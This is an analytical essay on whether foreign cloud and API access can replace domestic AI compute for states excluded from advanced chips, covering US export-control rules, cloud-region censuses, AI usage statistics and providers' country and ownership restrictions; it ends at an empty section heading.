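# Whether foreign cloud and API access can substitute for domestic AI compute

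## The argument that excluded states can rent AI instead of owning chips

AI compute means the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, and the data centres that house them. In early 2025 the United States held more than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity, and the United States and its closest allies together held more than three quarters, according to industry data in *The AI Diffusion Framework* from CSIS, a Washington policy institute. People and firms in countries with little compute of their own still use AI by sending requests over the internet to models that run abroad.

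The United States and China are the main supplier states, meaning states whose firms make or control the chips, clouds and models that others use. Since October 2022 the United States has applied export controls to advanced AI chips. Export controls require a government licence before a good, a technology or, in some cases, a service goes to foreigners. The first chip controls targeted China. In 2023 Washington extended them to several other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (Carnegie Endowment, *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread*, 2025). An excluded state is one that the suppliers' rules bar from advanced chips or allow only a limited number. Excluded states range from Iran, which gets none, to Poland and India, which would have faced a ceiling under a US rule of January 2025.

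Defenders of limits on chip access often describe them as narrow, arguing that an excluded state loses the means to build the most powerful models but its banks, hospitals and schools can keep buying AI services from foreign providers.

### The narrowness argument

The claim depends on the difference between training and inference. To train a model, developers pass huge amounts of data through a network and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. This takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took, and the machine producing it can be on another continent.

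Written out, the narrowness argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The danger lies in training frontier models, the most capable models existing at a given time.
2. Training a frontier model takes a large cluster of advanced chips.
3. Ordinary users need only inference.
4. Ordinary users can buy inference from abroad. (This is the premise under test.)
5. So denying chips to a state costs its ordinary users little.

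The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, gave official reasons for the first premise in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It warned that advanced models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. Most of those harms happen at inference, when somebody runs the model. Training still matters because it creates the dangerous model, and whoever holds the weights afterwards can run copies without anyone's permission.

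The second premise was sound for the models of the time. According to CSIS, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took roughly 25,000 chips to train. The third premise is weaker than it appears, because many firms and ministries want to adapt a model to their own language or records, which takes some further training. A whole country's inference can also occupy many chips, even though a single request occupies almost none.

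The same chips are used to train models and to run them, so a government that withholds chips to prevent training also withholds the capacity to run models locally. The claim that this loss is small holds only if excluded states can make up for it by buying inference from abroad.

### Four ways to obtain AI

"Buying AI from abroad" can mean four arrangements, which give the buyer very different amounts of control. Hosted model access, or API access, means sending requests over the internet to a model that runs on its provider's machines. The requests go through an application programming interface (API), a channel that lets one program send requests to another. Rented compute, which the industry calls infrastructure as a service, means hiring chips in someone else's data centre to run or train models the buyer chooses. The other two arrangements are forms of domestic compute, meaning the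 chips are on the state's own territory, and they differ in who owns and operates the chips.

| Way of obtaining AI | What the user controls | What stays with others |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model access | The requests, and the use of the answers | The model and its version, the terms of use, the chips, the ability to end the service |
| Rented compute | The choice of model, the software and data loaded onto the chips | The chips, physical access to them, the length and renewal of the lease |
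| Foreign-operated data centre on home soil | As a customer, much the same as with rented compute or hosted access; as a state, legal and physical power over the site | The chips and their daily operation |
| Domestically owned data centre | The chips, who may use them, and which available models they run | The supply of new chips, and the weights of closed models |

The rows cannot simply be ranked from worse to better, because a user who rents or owns chips still needs a model to run on them. The user can train one or use an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run on their own machines. Developers of closed models keep the weights and usually sell only hosted access. A ministry with its own data centre may therefore fully control a weaker model, while a small firm with an API account uses a stronger one it has no control over.

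Compute can also be domestic in some respects and foreign in others. In guidance on who should apply for chip authorisations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) notes that different parties may own a data centre, guard it, own its chips, secure its software and use its computing power. Even if a foreign firm fills all these roles, the data centre's location still matters. Winter-Levy (2024), in *The AI Export Dilemma*, a survey of US strategies, reports a worry among advocates of tight control that a host government could steal model weights from a data centre on its soil or seize the building. That possibility gives the host bargaining power that a customer of a distant cloud lacks.

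### The Diffusion Framework of January 2025

The Biden administration made the fullest attempt to put the narrowness argument into law when it issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in its last week in office. The framework sorted countries into three groups.

Eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, could buy chips almost without restriction. For states under a US arms embargo, and companies based in them, officials were to presume that every licence application should be denied. These states include China, Russia and Iran, but also Haiti, Lebanon, Cambodia and Zimbabwe, as the law firm Gibson Dunn explains in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025).

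The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) capped every other country at 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 to 2027. That measure multiplies a chip's rated speed by the length, in bits, of the numbers it handles. CSIS converts the allowance into 49,901 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the industry standard, at a cost of about $1.25 billion. As chips improve, the same allowance covers fewer of them: about 22,000 of the B200 model, or 13,200 of the GB300. The total computing power stays the same, but it shrinks relative to the new clusters being built elsewhere and to growing demand at home.

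There were several ways around the ceiling. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the fact sheet that accompanied the rule, lists them:

- Orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips needed no licence and did not count.
- A government that signed a security arrangement with Washington could double its country's ceiling.
- A company that met strict security standards could apply for an allowance of its own, up to 320,000 chips over two years.
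- Approved cloud companies from the allied group could place up to 7 percent of their worldwide AI capacity in any one capped country.

Under the framework, capped states could therefore have some domestic compute and would not rely on remote access alone. Countries whose demand exceeded their allowance would need remote access more, and embargoed states would need it most.

The framework also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations, a threshold that no model had yet reached, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Open-weight models were exempt, and so was any closed model less powerful than the best open one. Officials were to refuse licences by default for recipients based outside the allied group. However, a US or allied company could keep such weights in its own secure data centre in a capped country and sell access from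 there. Local buyers could therefore use a frontier model without holding its weights.

A rough calculation shows why the drafters did not rely on limiting chip numbers alone. If a capped country put its entire chip allowance in one cluster and a training run achieved 40 percent of the rated speed, the run would pass 10^26 operations in about two months. To rule out frontier training, the cap would have had to be far lower, which would have restricted inference much more.

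The conditions for approved data-centre operators show most clearly what a capped state could do through American clouds and APIs. Operators needed authorisation to train a model above the threshold for a customer based outside the allied group, but such customers could still rent chips to train smaller models. Operators could also fine-tune a model above the threshold, meaning adjust a finished model with further training, if this took no more than a quarter of the original training operations. Under the rule, API access and rented compute for inference "are not prohibited" unless the government places equivalent limits on computing inside the United States.

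The White House also promised embargoed states some access, saying the rule would keep them from training advanced systems on chips sold abroad "while still permitting access for general-purpose applications from telecommunications to banking". Gibson Dunn describes the conditions more broadly, as barring users from these states from renting AI infrastructure, but the certification that chip buyers had to sign covered only training models above the threshold.

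This is good evidence that the drafters meant ordinary use to continue, but weaker evidence that it would have been secure. The conditions left providers free to sell inference but did not oblige them to sell it to any given country or at any given price, and they expressly allowed for a later change of policy. The Carnegie Endowment judged that the rule would matter mainly to the few countries able to build major AI data centres, and that the rest could still benefit from most of the AI value chain. This narrowness argument assumes that foreign services are available.

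The framework was never tested in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would not enforce the rule, objecting among other things that it downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". A year later, Congress's audit office found the rule still legally in effect, in GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). The Bureau formally repealed it only in November 2026, as part of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that restricts large-scale renting by companies from embargoed states. The framework is therefore useful as a detailed design, but there is no capped country in which to measure how well rented AI filled the gap.

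### Why a supplier would rather rent than sell

Suppliers have their own reason to favour remote access, besides any concern for foreign hospitals. The clearest statement of it came in December 2023, when the bureau asked for public comments on its chip controls. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, compared a chip sold abroad with the same chip rented from a data centre.

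Once a chip has left the country, they argued, the exporting government knows the first buyer but has no direct control over resale. It cannot see what the chip computes or stop it from working. A cloud provider can check its customers' identities and refuse those who fail. It already meters each customer's computing use for billing, and heavy use can reveal a large training run. Because it supplies computing power only from moment to moment, it can restrict or cut off a customer at any stage.

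Their comparison comes with qualifications. Chips may one day have built-in mechanisms that limit their use, and a government can punish illegal resale after the fact. Metering measures how much computing a customer does, which is only a rough guide to its purpose. They were also writing about China and other embargoed states, and they advised against cutting whole countries off from cloud computing. They argued that under a broad ban, American firms would lose customers and demand would shift to less regulated providers. They wanted to leave access largely open because it could be closed quickly if a serious danger appeared.

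The same reasoning also applies easily to friendlier countries. The Carnegie Endowment says the framework's designers wanted American cloud companies to control access to AI in the capped states, to limit both smuggling and remote use by China.

The supplier values remote access because it can monitor, change and withdraw the service, but a buyer that wants a substitute for its own chips has reason to fear each of those powers. Better monitoring makes the supplier more willing to sell but gives a foreign defence ministry more reason not to buy. CSIS expected well-funded capped states to resent their AI plans depending on Washington's goodwill. Winter-Levy also reports a commercial risk that if American firms will serve a country only remotely, China might win it over by offering local data centres, with better service and more sovereignty.

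This tension does not refute the narrowness argument. A provider that can withdraw service may have no plan to do so, and one that cuts off paying customers loses income and, in time, influence. Many buyers would accept the risk, as they do for other imported services. But because access can be withdrawn, the fact that an API is for sale is only weak evidence that it can replace a data centre.

### Six conditions of substitution

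To replace domestic compute, remote access must meet as many as six conditions, depending on the user. A student who wants help with an essay needs only two or three of them, while an army needs nearly all. Remote access can also fail a condition partially, which ends some uses but not others.

- Permission: the supplier state's rules, and the provider's own terms, must allow the sale to this user in this country.
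- Legality: the user's own law must allow the data to go where the model runs. Data localization, a legal duty to store or process certain data inside the country, can forbid it.
- Suitability for state use: the service must be fit for government and military work, including work that a state will not let a foreign company see.
- Speed: answers must arrive quickly and reliably enough for the task, over the network connections that the country actually has.
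- Price: renting must cost no more than the user can pay, in a currency it can obtain, and must compare tolerably with the cost of building.
- Continuity: the service must last as long as the need for it. The danger here is a cutoff, the withdrawal of a service by its provider or by the provider's government against the user's wishes, and the withdrawal of models made by the US developer Anthropic in June 2026 is the recent example.

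## What countries without AI data centres already obtain from abroad

There is a good deal of evidence that ordinary users can buy inference from abroad, because much of the world already gets its AI that way. Oxford researchers have mapped where the large cloud companies offer AI chips, and Microsoft estimates how many people in each country use AI. Several countries near the top of Microsoft's ranking had no AI chips in any of the clouds on the first Oxford map.

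### Where the cloud companies keep their AI chips

Cloud companies keep the number of chips at each site secret, so *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) uses the information they show customers. Anyone renting from a public cloud, a commercial service open to all paying customers, has to choose a "region", a cluster of linked data centres near a named city. The provider lists the chips on offer in each region. The paper records which regions offered Nvidia's main AI chips in October 2023, based on the websites and customer menus of six providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China).

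The study sorted countries by the kind of AI chip available in their cloud regions. "Compute North" countries had chips suited to training models, either the A100 of 2020 or the H100 of 2023. "Compute South" countries had only the V100 of 2017, which is more useful for running finished models. "Compute Desert" countries had none. The six providers ran 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of those regions, in 30 countries, had AI chips. The country table lists 17 countries in the North and 13 in the South. Another nine had cloud regions without AI chips, and the rest of the world had no regions.

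In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu repeated the census with three European providers added, covering about 70 percent of the world market. They found 225 regions, 132 of them with AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. These 132 were in 33 countries, 24 with chips for training and nine with chips suited only to inference. For the same research, the consultancy Deloitte gives a total of 34 countries and TechRepublic's *Global Divide* gives 32, but only 33 matches the sum of 24 and nine.

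Of the 132 AI regions, the United States had 26, China 22 and the European Union 27. Brazil was the only host in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa. Two years earlier, the researchers had also found V100 chips in Argentina, Chile and Peru, so a country can stop counting as a host when a provider changes what it offers or the standard for an AI chip rises. Ownership was even more concentrated, with American companies running 87 of the regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, The Decoder reports.

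The census omits companies' own clusters, government-funded supercomputers and small local cloud firms. It also records only whether a chip is available, so a region with a few dozen counts the same as one with tens of thousands. Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked ten experts, who generally agreed that American regions probably held more of any given chip than regions elsewhere. Counting the chips would therefore make the map look more unequal. The OECD now runs an automated version of the census that separates chips good enough for fine-tuning from those that can only run models, but it cannot count the chips either.

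A "desert" on this map is therefore a country where nobody can rent an AI chip locally from a major cloud, though a university or army laboratory there may still have some. This measure is tolerable for testing the narrowness argument, since ordinary firms rarely get to use those chips, but it will make some countries look more dependent on foreign compute than they are.

### How much compute crosses borders

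The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* calls compute "highly tradable across borders" and the most traded of the four AI ingredients it tracks. The United States supplied 87 percent of the world's exports of cloud computing and data storage from 2016 to 2021. Over those years, China's share rose from 1 percent to 6 percent, Germany's fell from 10 percent to 6 percent, and all other countries together accounted for about 1 percent. American exports of these services grew by 23 percent a year from 2006 and reached $8.3 billion in 2023.

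A trade that large and that fast-growing is evidence that customers can use compute without housing it. But the Bank's figures also contain a reason for doubt. If imports made up for missing data centres, the countries with the fewest data centres ought to rely on imports the most. The Bank's figures by income group suggest otherwise:

| Countries by income | Share of world data-centre capacity, June 2025 | Share of US cloud exports, 2023 |
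|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 84% |
| Upper-middle | 18% | 14% |
| Lower-middle | 5% | 2% |
| Low | under 0.1% | 0% |

Poor countries are short of both data centres and imported cloud services. The capacity column covers co-location centres, which rent space and power to other companies for their machines, and it includes the United States, which has nearly 40 percent of the total. Excluding the United States, high-income countries have roughly three-fifths of the capacity and buy 84 percent of the exports. Lower-middle-income countries, which include India, have about 8 percent of the capacity and buy 2 percent of the exports.

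The export figures cover every kind of cloud computing, however, and the World Bank warns that they may be far too low. Trade statistics can miss sales that pass through a local subsidiary and services that providers give away, such as free chatbot accounts. The $8.3 billion is only 4 percent of the three big American providers' revenue.

The Bank calls foreign access "a partial substitute" for domestic compute, and says the extent depends on the technical design of the computing, network delay, the cost of moving data, and privacy and sovereignty. For countries that still lack basic networks, it recommends spending on broadband first, so that households and small firms can use AI applications without the country having to build large data centres. This recommendation is close to the narrowness argument, and it comes from a development bank that has no chips of its own to protect.

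### Countries that use a lot of AI and host little

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given quarter. According to its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), the company takes anonymised records of activity on its own systems and adjusts them for device market shares, internet access and population. Microsoft sells AI, so it has an interest in the subject. Its measure also counts a person who asked one question during the quarter the same as a person who works with AI all day.

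By this measure, 17.8 percent of the world's working-age population used AI in the first quarter of 2026 and 18.8 percent in the second, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). The second-quarter ranking covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). In the 2025 census, major clouds offered AI chips in only 33 countries, so people use AI in more than a hundred economies where none of those clouds offers AI chips.

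The table shows first-quarter use alongside the Oxford count of October 2023, the latest with a full breakdown by country. The usage figures come from Microsoft's report, as well as Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) for the United States, Middle East AI News' *UAE leads the world in AI adoption with 70% workplace usage* for Qatar, the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) for Japan, and RYT9 for Thailand.

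| Country | Cloud regions with AI chips, October 2023 | Of these, regions with A100 chips | Working-age people using AI, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 0 | 0 | 70.1% |
| Singapore | 5 | 2 | 63.4% |
| Norway | 0 | 0 | 48.6% |
| Ireland | 2 | 2 | 48.4% |
| France | 1 | 1 | 47.8% |
| Qatar | 0 | 0 | 41.8% |
| United States | 22 | 18 | 31.3% |
| Japan | 4 | 3 | 22.5% |
| Thailand | 2 | 0 | 12.4% |

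The most useful comparison is between Norway, Ireland and France, three rich European countries with good networks whose rates of AI use differ by less than one percentage point. Ireland and France had chips fit for training in their public clouds, while Norway had no AI chips in its one cloud region. In countries like these, distance to the data centre does not seem to keep people from using AI. Similarly, Spain had no AI chips in either of its two cloud regions, but Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) lists it among the leaders in use.

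The Emirates are a more striking but less clear-cut case. They ranked first in the world for AI use despite the US chip controls. But the figures in the two columns are more than two years apart, and the country has changed in the meantime. Deloitte lists a one-gigawatt AI cluster, Stargate UAE, among the region's major projects. The Emirates are good evidence that AI use can outpace the local supply of cloud chips, but they are no longer a good example of a country doing without those chips.

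The lower rows show that having chips does not guarantee widespread use. The United States had more A100 regions than any other country but ranked 21st in use. Japan had three A100 regions, but its usage rate was less than half of Norway's. Thailand had two regions with older chips, and its usage rate was well below the world average.

A country's chatbot queries may be processed abroad even if it has a local cloud region. A provider that rents out AI chips in Japan can still serve its chatbot to users in Tokyo from Texas. Some AI use in countries that host AI chips is therefore also remote, which makes the case for substitution a little stronger than the table suggests.

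### Why the comparison does not settle the question

Many of the things that attract data centres, such as money and reliable electricity, also lead more people to use AI. The World Bank cites a finding that more than 60 percent of developing countries face serious energy security problems, which make data centres expensive to run and cloud services harder to use. It also reports that free cloud credits often go unused in developing countries because too few people know how to set up and manage the systems. More chips or a cheaper API would not fix this skills shortage.

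Microsoft estimates that AI use rose from 24.7 percent in the second half of 2025 to 28.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026 in the Global North, and from 14.1 to 16.2 percent in the Global South, widening the gap by two percentage points. It attributes the leading countries' position to early investment in digital infrastructure, skills and government use of AI. Language also affects use. Japan's share rose to 24.7 percent in the second quarter, the largest proportional gain, and Microsoft's previous report had already noted the benefit of models that handle Japanese better.

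Norway's high use and Thailand's low use therefore do not show whether remote access can substitute for domestic chips. A proper test would compare countries alike in income, networks and language but different in domestic compute, or follow one country before and after it lost access to chips. The three-way European comparison is a rough version of the first test, but it covers only rich countries, and Norwegians can use data centres elsewhere in Europe.

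Microsoft's figures support substitution for individuals and office work, but they provide little evidence about hospitals or ministries. A person asking a chatbot to fix a letter can wait a few seconds and leave out anything private, and another service will probably do if the first is down. A hospital that wants AI to read its patient records has to satisfy health law, connect the model to its own systems and keep working when the connection fails. The World Bank expects firms in finance and health care to hesitate to use cloud services where data rules are unclear, and it notes that live speech recognition and robot control work better close to the data centre. A country could score well on Microsoft's measure without meeting any of these requirements.

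They are also weak evidence about rented compute, because using a generative AI product mostly means using a hosted model. There is less evidence on renting chips from abroad, and it is less encouraging. Worldcrunch, drawing on reporting by *The New York Times*, describes researchers in Kenya who had to rent supercomputer time abroad and work at night to avoid disturbing other internet users. They got their computing done, but a bank or a government office could not easily work under those conditions. In Argentina, according to the NZ Herald, one of the country's most advanced AI computing hubs was in a converted room at the National University of Córdoba.

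Demand for fine-tuning and training models is growing, and this work requires chips, whether rented or owned. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed projects from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that most countries with model projects fine-tune open-weight models on local data. As of June 2026, it also counts 21 projects that train their own below-frontier models from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024.

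Most of the countries that look comfortable with foreign AI are not excluded states. Norway, Ireland, France and Spain were among the eighteen allies that the 2025 framework would have let buy chips almost freely. A Norwegian company that dislikes its American provider's terms can rent from a European one or build its own data centre, and the provider knows this. An excluded state may find the same service adequate on an ordinary day, but it negotiates without those alternatives. The Emirates and Qatar are closer to the excluded states, since the framework would have put a ceiling on their chip purchases, but both are rich and neither was under an arms embargo. Embargoed states are even further from Norway's position, because the supplier's rules may block the service as well as the chips.

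## Which states and companies are allowed to buy access

An excluded state can use foreign AI in place of its own chips only if providers may lawfully sell to it and choose to. Providers of hosted models largely decide for themselves which countries to sell to, and the big American ones sell to nearly all of them, including several that the US bars from buying advanced chips. The main exceptions are China, Russia and Iran. Even Chinese companies could rent compute for a long time, but since 19 November 2026 a US rule has in effect required a licence before data centres abroad rent large amounts to them.

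### Where the American providers sell hosted models

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* listed 188 places where customers may use its API. The company may suspend accounts that connect from anywhere else. It also blocks customers who pay from an unsupported country, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, so a Russian developer who connects through Kazakhstan would also need a foreign bank card. Permission can vary within a country, as in Ukraine, which OpenAI lists "with certain exceptions".

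Google has a similar list for its Gemini API. The table compares the two lists for some of the states under a US arms embargo in January 2025. Under the Diffusion Framework, issued that month, officials were to deny chip licences for these states by default.

| State | OpenAI API, May 2026 | Google Gemini API, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China, including Hong Kong and Macau | No | No |
| Russia, Belarus | No | No |
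| Iran, Syria, Cuba, North Korea | No | No |
| Afghanistan, Myanmar | Yes | No |
| Venezuela | No | Yes |
| Haiti, Lebanon, Libya, Sudan, Zimbabwe | Yes | Yes |

A company in Harare would struggle to get a licence for a rack of Nvidia's best chips, but it can open an account with either provider. The narrowness argument holds for the states in the last row, as far as permission is concerned. Few places are on neither list, but they hold about 1.7 billion people, roughly a fifth of the world's population, most of them in China.

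US law explains only part of the lists. American sanctions restrict most trade with Iran, Cuba and North Korea, but no comparable sanction covers the whole of China. OpenAI and Google are subject to the same law but disagree about Afghanistan, Myanmar and Venezuela, so some of the refusals must reflect the companies' own judgement. Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?*, which covers its chatbot app, omits the Central African Republic, which OpenAI and Google both serve. A customer in a small embargoed state may therefore be refused by one provider and accepted by another. Google also suggests that people in unlisted places try Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses, so absence from its list does not always rule out access.

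### Companies refused because of their owners

China was never on OpenAI's list of supported countries, but developers there used the API anyway, often by disguising their location. In June 2024 OpenAI warned them that it would start blocking API traffic from unsupported places on 9 July. This closed the simplest route but did not stop a Chinese company from opening an account through a subsidiary in, say, Singapore.

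Anthropic closed that second route for its own models in September 2025. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported region, wherever it operates. This includes companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in such a region. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel firms to share data or help the intelligence services, and that subsidiaries abroad cannot easily resist. It also feared distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers.

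Providers' ownership rules affect companies even in countries that the chip rules barely restrict. If a Chinese group bought a German machine maker, the company would lose access to Claude, although Germany could buy chips almost freely under every version of the US controls. The company could look for another provider, unless the others adopted the same test. No export control required Anthropic to adopt this rule. Buyers therefore have to satisfy both the supplier state's law and the provider's terms, which can be stricter.

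China also restricts the trade. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to foreign services offered to the public in China and let regulators order blocks on those that do not comply. The measures exempt companies that use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a Chinese engineering firm that wanted an American model for its own staff would have more trouble with the provider's terms than with these measures.

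People in China mostly cannot legally use American hosted models, though some may still get access. China also has its own chips, clouds and model developers, so it is a poor example of a state that must rent compute or go without. Russia and Iran are closer to that position, though their companies may be able to buy from Chinese providers or run open-weight models on whatever chips they have.

### How Chinese companies rented chips they could not buy

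US export controls developed around things that cross borders. A company exports a chip by shipping it abroad, and exports software by sending the code abroad or letting a foreigner download it. When a customer in Shanghai logs in to a server in Malaysia, the chip stays in Malaysia and only data crosses the border.

In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a cloud was not subject to its regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014. It took the same view of software that a company hosts on an American server for foreigners to use, provided they cannot download the program or receive its code. The law firm Wiley describes this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) and concludes that, until November 2026, US export controls did not bar data centres from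 giving remote access to customers in countries that could not receive the chips.

The chip controls of 2022 and 2023 did not change this position. A Chinese company needed a licence to buy advanced chips even for a subsidiary outside China, because the controls followed the location of the parent company. But a company based in Singapore could buy the same chips without a licence, install them in Malaysia and lease them to the Chinese company. This was legal as long as the chips stayed in Malaysia and the operator was not a front for someone else.

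The best-known example is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. That is almost ten times what CSIS estimated a capped country's entire allowance would cost under the Diffusion Framework.

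US officials also suspect Megaspeed of sending chips into China, which would be smuggling, a legally distinct activity from selling remote access. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers shipped through it to Malaysia. A rental business is good cover for smuggling because it has an ordinary reason to order chips in bulk.

The legality of some of the earlier renting is now in dispute. In the new rule, the Bureau makes several assertions about past data-centre deployments that served Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls these assertions "significant but contestable". The opinions of 2009 and 2014 remain the best evidence that renting itself was legal.

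Congress tried to close the gap first, with the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced the bill in 2025, and the House passed it in January 2026. In mid-November ABC News listed several other chip bills before the Senate but reported no Senate vote on this one. By then the administration had acted without the bill, using powers Congress granted in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

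### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau's earlier opinions help to explain the new rule's roundabout design. The rule does not make a login an export. Instead, it requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if they will go into a data centre that sells a lot of computing power to certain companies. To find out whether this applies, a supplier or operator has to work through several questions:

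1. Does the customer, or its ultimate parent company, have its headquarters in Macau or a state under a US arms embargo? There are more than 20 such states, including China, Russia, Iran, Cuba, Libya and Sudan, and Hong Kong counts as part of China.
2. Will the data centre provide such customers with more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", the total processing performance of the chips added together? The Bureau counts linked data centres as one if they share resources and balance work between them.
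3. Does the party moving the chips have "knowledge" of this? In US export law, that includes being aware that it is highly probable.
4. Is the computing for something other than a commercial recommender system, such as the software with which an online shop suggests products? The rule exempts those systems.

If the answer to all four questions is yes, the supplier or operator needs a licence. Officials will decide applications case by case, with no presumption of refusal. The data centre's ownership makes no difference at this stage, so an American cloud company in Malaysia faces the same questions as a Malaysian one.

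The threshold equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips by CSIS's conversion, or about 330 of the newer B200s. A customer running 760 H100s at 40 percent of their rated speed would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the Diffusion Framework's cutoff for a frontier model. The threshold is therefore far below what a frontier developer needs, and it also applies to much computing unrelated to frontier training.

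The limit still leaves room for ordinary inference. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 billion operations to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). At 10 percent of their rated speed, 760 H100s could produce about 46 billion tokens a day, enough for 46 million answers of 1,000 tokens each. A Sudanese university or a mid-sized Chinese bank could rent all it needs without coming near the limit. Chinese firms that train models or serve them to tens of millions of people have the most to lose.

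The limit is tighter if it applies to all such customers of a data centre together, as Morrison Foerster's summary suggests. A large site could then cross it by serving many small Chinese clients. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider keeping those clients' computing separate from everyone else's. Some providers may find it simpler to turn these clients away, and small, harmless buyers would lose access because of a rule aimed at large ones.

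New arrangements have needed a licence since 19 November 2026. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one, "or face future export restrictions". Those restrictions would affect the supply of new chips, which cloud companies need to keep their equipment current. The Bureau will accept public comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may still change after the rule has taken effect.

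Two other provisions make evasion harder. The first covers later changes of use, so a Malaysian operator that buys chips to serve local banks needs a licence if it later leases 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer, even if it bought the chips second-hand. The second removes an exemption that US export law often gives foreign products with only a little American content, so an American chip stays subject to export controls inside a server built elsewhere.

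Operators must also check who owns their customers, directly and indirectly. Governments have reason to make sure they do, because the Commerce Department has promised to watch for countries that tolerate evasion. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists the possible penalties as import restrictions, new licence requirements and addition to the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods. So a country that lets its data centres serve Chinese developers could endanger its own supply of chips.

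### Whether the rule covers hosted models

The rule covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power, but it is unclear whether buying a hosted model's answers counts as indirect access.

Some of the wording supports a broad reading, but it mainly shows that the control covers inference on rented chips, not that buying a finished model's answers is the same as renting the chips behind it. The control applies to computing supplied "to or for" a company, and the Bureau of Industry and Security names running advanced models, as well as training them, among the dangers it wants to prevent. The exemption for recommender systems also suggests that inference is covered, because those systems do a great deal of it.

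The Bureau's older position supports a narrower reading, because it did not treat the remote use of hosted software as an export. Wiley judges that the new rule limits this carve-out without entirely overturning it. Location probably matters as well, since the licence applies when chips go abroad or change use in a foreign country. A model that runs in a data centre in Texas therefore appears to be outside the rule, even when the customer is in Beijing.

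The legal question matters little in practice for most buyers, since a single API customer would need enormous traffic to keep 760 H100s busy. It matters more for a large Chinese internet company that buys answers in bulk from a data centre in Southeast Asia. But OpenAI's country list and Anthropic's ownership test already restrict such a company's access to those two developers' models, so the legal doubt mostly concerns models from other developers.

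The rule also repeals the Diffusion Framework's special export category for model weights, as Morrison Foerster notes. This removes one barrier to hosted access. A US developer that wants to host a closed model in a data centre in India or Kenya and sell access from there no longer has to consider that category's licence requirement.

### Chip licences for five more countries

The rule also now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" to unauthorised buyers. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

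Companies based in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, do not need this licence as long as the exporter files monthly reports. An American cloud company building a data centre in Malaysia can therefore order its chips at once, while a Malaysian company planning to use the same chips for the same local customers has to apply for a licence, wait for a decision and persuade its lenders that it will be approved.

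The Bureau justifies the exemption by the risk of diversion, which has some logic, since Washington can inspect and punish an American company more easily than a foreign one. But whatever the motive, the delay and uncertainty of the application process favour American operators, even if officials eventually approve most applications. Malaysia or Brazil may host many more chips, but in buildings that foreign companies own and run.

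Customers in the five countries lose little immediate access, because all five are on both the OpenAI and Google lists and their companies can rent chips from American clouds at home or abroad. The rule burdens local firms that want to own the chips and governments that want them to. It is only a few weeks old, and how heavy the burden will be depends on the Bureau's licensing decisions.

### What each group of states can buy

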